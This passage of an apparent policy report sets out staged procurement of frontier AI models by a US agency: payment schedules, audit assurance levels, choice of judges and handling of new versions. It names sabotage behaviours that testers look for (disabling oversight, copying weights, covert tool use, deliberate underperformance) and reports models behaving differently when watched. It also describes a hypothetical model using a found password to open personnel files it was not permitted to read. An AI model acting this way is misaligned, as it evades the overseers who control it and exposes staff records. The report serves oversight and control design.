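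For the sabotage tests in stage 2, Apollo Research lists behaviours to look for, including disabling oversight, copying the model's own weights elsewhere, secretly using a restricted tool and doing badly on purpose. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to, and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies (Krywko, 2026, *AI leaders want to slow frontier AI*). Although the differences were small on average, testers should work through ordinary staff accounts so that the agency learns how the model behaves with employees such as clerks.

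### What a failed pilot would cost

Under the schedule in the table, the suppliers receive 25% of the money, or $50 million, before either pilot has succeeded. A schedule with larger early payments might pay $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million for the first four stages, a total of $140 million, or 70%. Orbital had received 70% of the price of its first three missions before Cygnus reached the space station.

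| What fails | Lost under the 70% schedule | Lost under the 25% schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Both suppliers, in isolated testing | $20m | $4m |
| Both suppliers, in the audit | $50m | $14m |
| Both suppliers, at the end of the pilot | $140m | $50m |
| One supplier, at the end of the pilot | $70m | $25m |

The schedule also changes the suppliers' incentives. Suppose each spends $35 million on engineers, secure computing and staff time by the end of the pilot. Under the 70% schedule, a supplier whose pilot fails has received $70 million and comes out $35 million ahead. Under the 25% schedule, it has received $25 million and loses $10 million. The 25% schedule therefore gives a supplier that expects to fail a reason to drop out early. It also gives suppliers a stronger reason to hide bad results, since $75 million depends on the pilot, so it needs a more independent judge.

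This protection means that by the end of the pilot, each supplier has received $45 million less than under the generous schedule, and the gap closes only as the payments for wider use come in. Borrowing $45 million for two years at 10% would cost $9 million. OpenAI earns more than $45 million in a day, so the delay would barely affect it. A small developer might have to raise the money from investors first, which Rocketplane Kistler failed to do.

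If both suppliers add the interest to their prices, the agency pays $18 million to avoid risking $90 million. Financially, that is worthwhile only if the chance that both pilots fail is above 20%. This calculation oversimplifies by assuming that the two pilots pass or fail together. One of NASA's three COTS agreements ended in failure, but three is a tiny sample, and the risks of rockets differ from those of AI.

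The 25% schedule could also delay wider use. With less money in hand, the suppliers would probably wait for the pilot's result before connecting their models to the rest of the agency's systems, instead of doing so during the pilot. Suppose this delays wider use by six months. If the chance of failure is 40%, the 25% schedule saves an expected $36 million, or $18 million after the higher prices. With a 60% chance of success, the expected delay is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months. The agency therefore gains from waiting only if a month of full use is worth less than $18 million ÷ 3.6, or $5 million.

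An agency that badly needs the assistant could therefore reasonably pay more up front, as NASA did for its first few cargo missions. But money already spent makes a buyer reluctant to stop, and these calculations leave out that effect. A better way to save time is to pay separately, during the pilot, for things either model could use, such as secure servers and staff training.

### How much an audit can establish

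An audit can mean a few weeks of questioning a model or years of access to a whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Their January 2026 cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly questioning the model from outside | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
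| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems in whatever the auditors did not sample, secret training runs, long-running concealment | $1m or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
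| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on the computing hardware and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report after three weeks that it had found no sign that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The AAL-2 audit takes longer but relies much less on the company's claims.

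Stage 1 has no assurance level because the supplier is describing itself. Isolated testing corresponds roughly to AAL-1, and the audit in stage 3 should reach AAL-2. During the pilot, the auditor continues one AAL-2 check, confirming that the model in use is the one it examined.

Wider use is harder to match to an assurance level. For work in which a hidden fault could kill someone or expose classified files, the agency would want AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if companies and governments invested quickly, but called that date uncertain. They added that a very sceptical reader still would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes are very high. Until someone has performed an AAL-3 audit, the contract should limit stage 5 to work for which AAL-2 is enough.

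Finding people who can do the audits is harder than paying for them. Two AAL-2 audits would cost from about $2 million, or 1% of the contract. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because even a million documents can be useless. The contract should therefore guarantee interviews with named kinds of staff. If the supplier refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as Brundage and colleagues recommend and as financial auditors do.

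### Who should judge

| Judge | Expertise | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buying agency | Knows the work but often lacks AI specialists | Wants the purchase to succeed | Its own users and records |
| The government's testing institute, CAISSI | Has tested many frontier models | No stake in the sale, but close to the White House | Unreleased models that developers volunteer |
| A private auditor | Varies, and few people are qualified | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract guarantees |
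| A federally funded research centre | Experienced in AI and cybersecurity | Takes no money from developers but has a government sponsor | Secure buildings, and company records if the contract guarantees them |

The agency should decide what it needs and whether to buy. It should not also judge the evidence, because its managers will be under pressure to show progress.

CAISI is the obvious alternative, but its position has weakened. Its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A developer in dispute with the administration, as Anthropic has been, would have reason to doubt the centre's verdict.

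The six companies that signed the White House's AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) explains in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord*. An agency could ask for both the auditor's report and the standards in stage 1. It should treat the report as the supplier's evidence, because the supplier chose the auditor.

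From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with checks for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have no such requirement. The audit asks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit would save a federal auditor some work on the company's procedures but would not show that a model suits a particular agency.

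Nobody yet accredits frontier AI auditors as the contract would ideally require. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund them. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client pays 10% or 15% of its fees. By that standard, a firm doing a $1 million audit would need yearly income of about $7 million to $10 million, which could rule out small specialists. If the agency chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor depends less on the developer but has an interest in pleasing the agency.

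Mingyan Liu proposed using federally funded research centres for the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, and they would also suit a purchase. Her article for the Federation of American Scientists names four candidates, including Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and explains that they stay independent of developers because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that such centres can also recruit from the same pool as industry, unlike an ordinary government office.

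The four centres already work for the Defense Department, so they would be less independent if that department were the buyer. A centre whose sponsor is not buying the model would probably be best. The illustrative contract gives the tests to such a centre because the same staff can repeat them whenever something changes. The auditor examines the company, and CAISI advises on methods. The agency pays for this work separately from the $200 million. The contract names one judge for every criterion, because with so many bodies involved, each might assume that another has checked it.

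### A new version in the middle of the pilot

On day 50 of the pilot, one supplier releases a more capable version of its model. The supplier's salespeople and many of the 300 staff want the agency to switch. Switching immediately would put an untested model on live records and make the first 50 days nearly worthless as evidence.

The old version therefore stays in the pilot. The new one goes back to stage 2 and repeats all the isolated tests, with fresh questions, under the research centre's supervision. The auditor then spends a month reviewing what the supplier changed in training and safeguards. Together, these steps take about three months, so the new version is ready roughly two weeks after the old one finishes its pilot. If the old version has passed, it goes into wider use while the new one goes through its own pilot.

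The second pilot could be shorter, but a shorter pilot would support a weaker claim. By the 3/n rule, a full 100-day pilot of 300,000 requests without a serious failure supports a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. A 50-day pilot would support only a rate below 1 in 50,000. The official could accept the weaker figure for office drafting and insist on the full 100 days for software that runs the agency's systems.

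Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new review. The contract avoids that argument by requiring one after any change to the weights. Whichever side wants the change pays for the repeat tests. The supplier must also keep the approved version running for at least a year. It will dislike this rule because old versions take up computing capacity, and it may charge extra to comply. Without the rule, a supplier could force the agency to choose between an untested model and none.

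### A serious incident after approval

Four months into wider use, one supplier's model finds an administrator's password in a shared document and uses it to open personnel files it has no permission to read. A monitor raises an alarm, and the duty officer switches the model off at once, without having to prove anything first. Staff move to the other supplier's model.

The research centre takes its own copy of the logs, so the investigation does not depend on records the supplier or the model could alter. The agency withholds the next quarterly payment of $7.5 million. It has paid the supplier $47.5 million and still holds $52.5 million. Under the 70% schedule it would hold only about $26 million, and the supplier would have less reason to help.

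The centre has 60 days to find the cause. What happens next depends on its answer.

| Cause | What the supplier or agency repeats | Judge | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency left permissions too wide | The sabotage tests, with corrected permissions | Research centre | Agency official |
| The model ignores limits it understands | All isolated testing, the audit of related training, then a 50-day pilot | Research centre and auditor | Agency official |
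| The supplier knew of earlier cases and hid them | Every stage from the documents onward, if the agency does not end the contract | Auditor | Agency head |
| Nobody can explain it | Nothing, and the model stays off | Research centre | Nobody until new evidence appears |

The last rule is harsh on a supplier that has done nothing wrong, but NASA accepted unexplained thruster faults on Starliner and then put a crew aboard.

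The centre also tests the other supplier's model in the same situation. Two frontier models may share a weakness, as models from several developers did when the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July incident. If the second model also fails, the agency has to switch off both, so it should keep enough trained staff to do its urgent work without either.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States has no general requirement for organisations using AI to check whether a system still meets the conditions of its approval. The contract therefore has to create that duty for the agency. It also has to require the supplier to report similar incidents at other customers within a day, since they could matter just as much as the agency's own.

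### Which parts have a precedent

| Element | Precedent | What remains untried |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment for each result | COTS, and the fusion programme since | Payment for safety evidence about a frontier model |
| Two suppliers | Dragon brought home Starliner's crew | Whether two frontier models fail independently |
| Safety officials who control access | The space station programme | The same control over each new use of a model |
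| Isolated testing | Government institutes have tested dozens of models | A pass mark that releases money |
| Outside assessor, with the agency deciding | FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services | A research centre judging frontier models for a buyer |
| Independent audit | Early pilots at AAL-1 | AAL-2 as a condition of purchase, and any audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 |
| Small trial before a large purchase | Maven's first contracts | Restarting the trial when the product changes |
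| Approval that lapses after a change | Aviation and information security | A product that changes every few months |

The rule on new versions is the most likely to fail, because suppliers may release them faster than the centre can test them. An agency could try that rule first on a contract worth a few million dollars, where new versions would arrive just as often but a mistake would cost much less.
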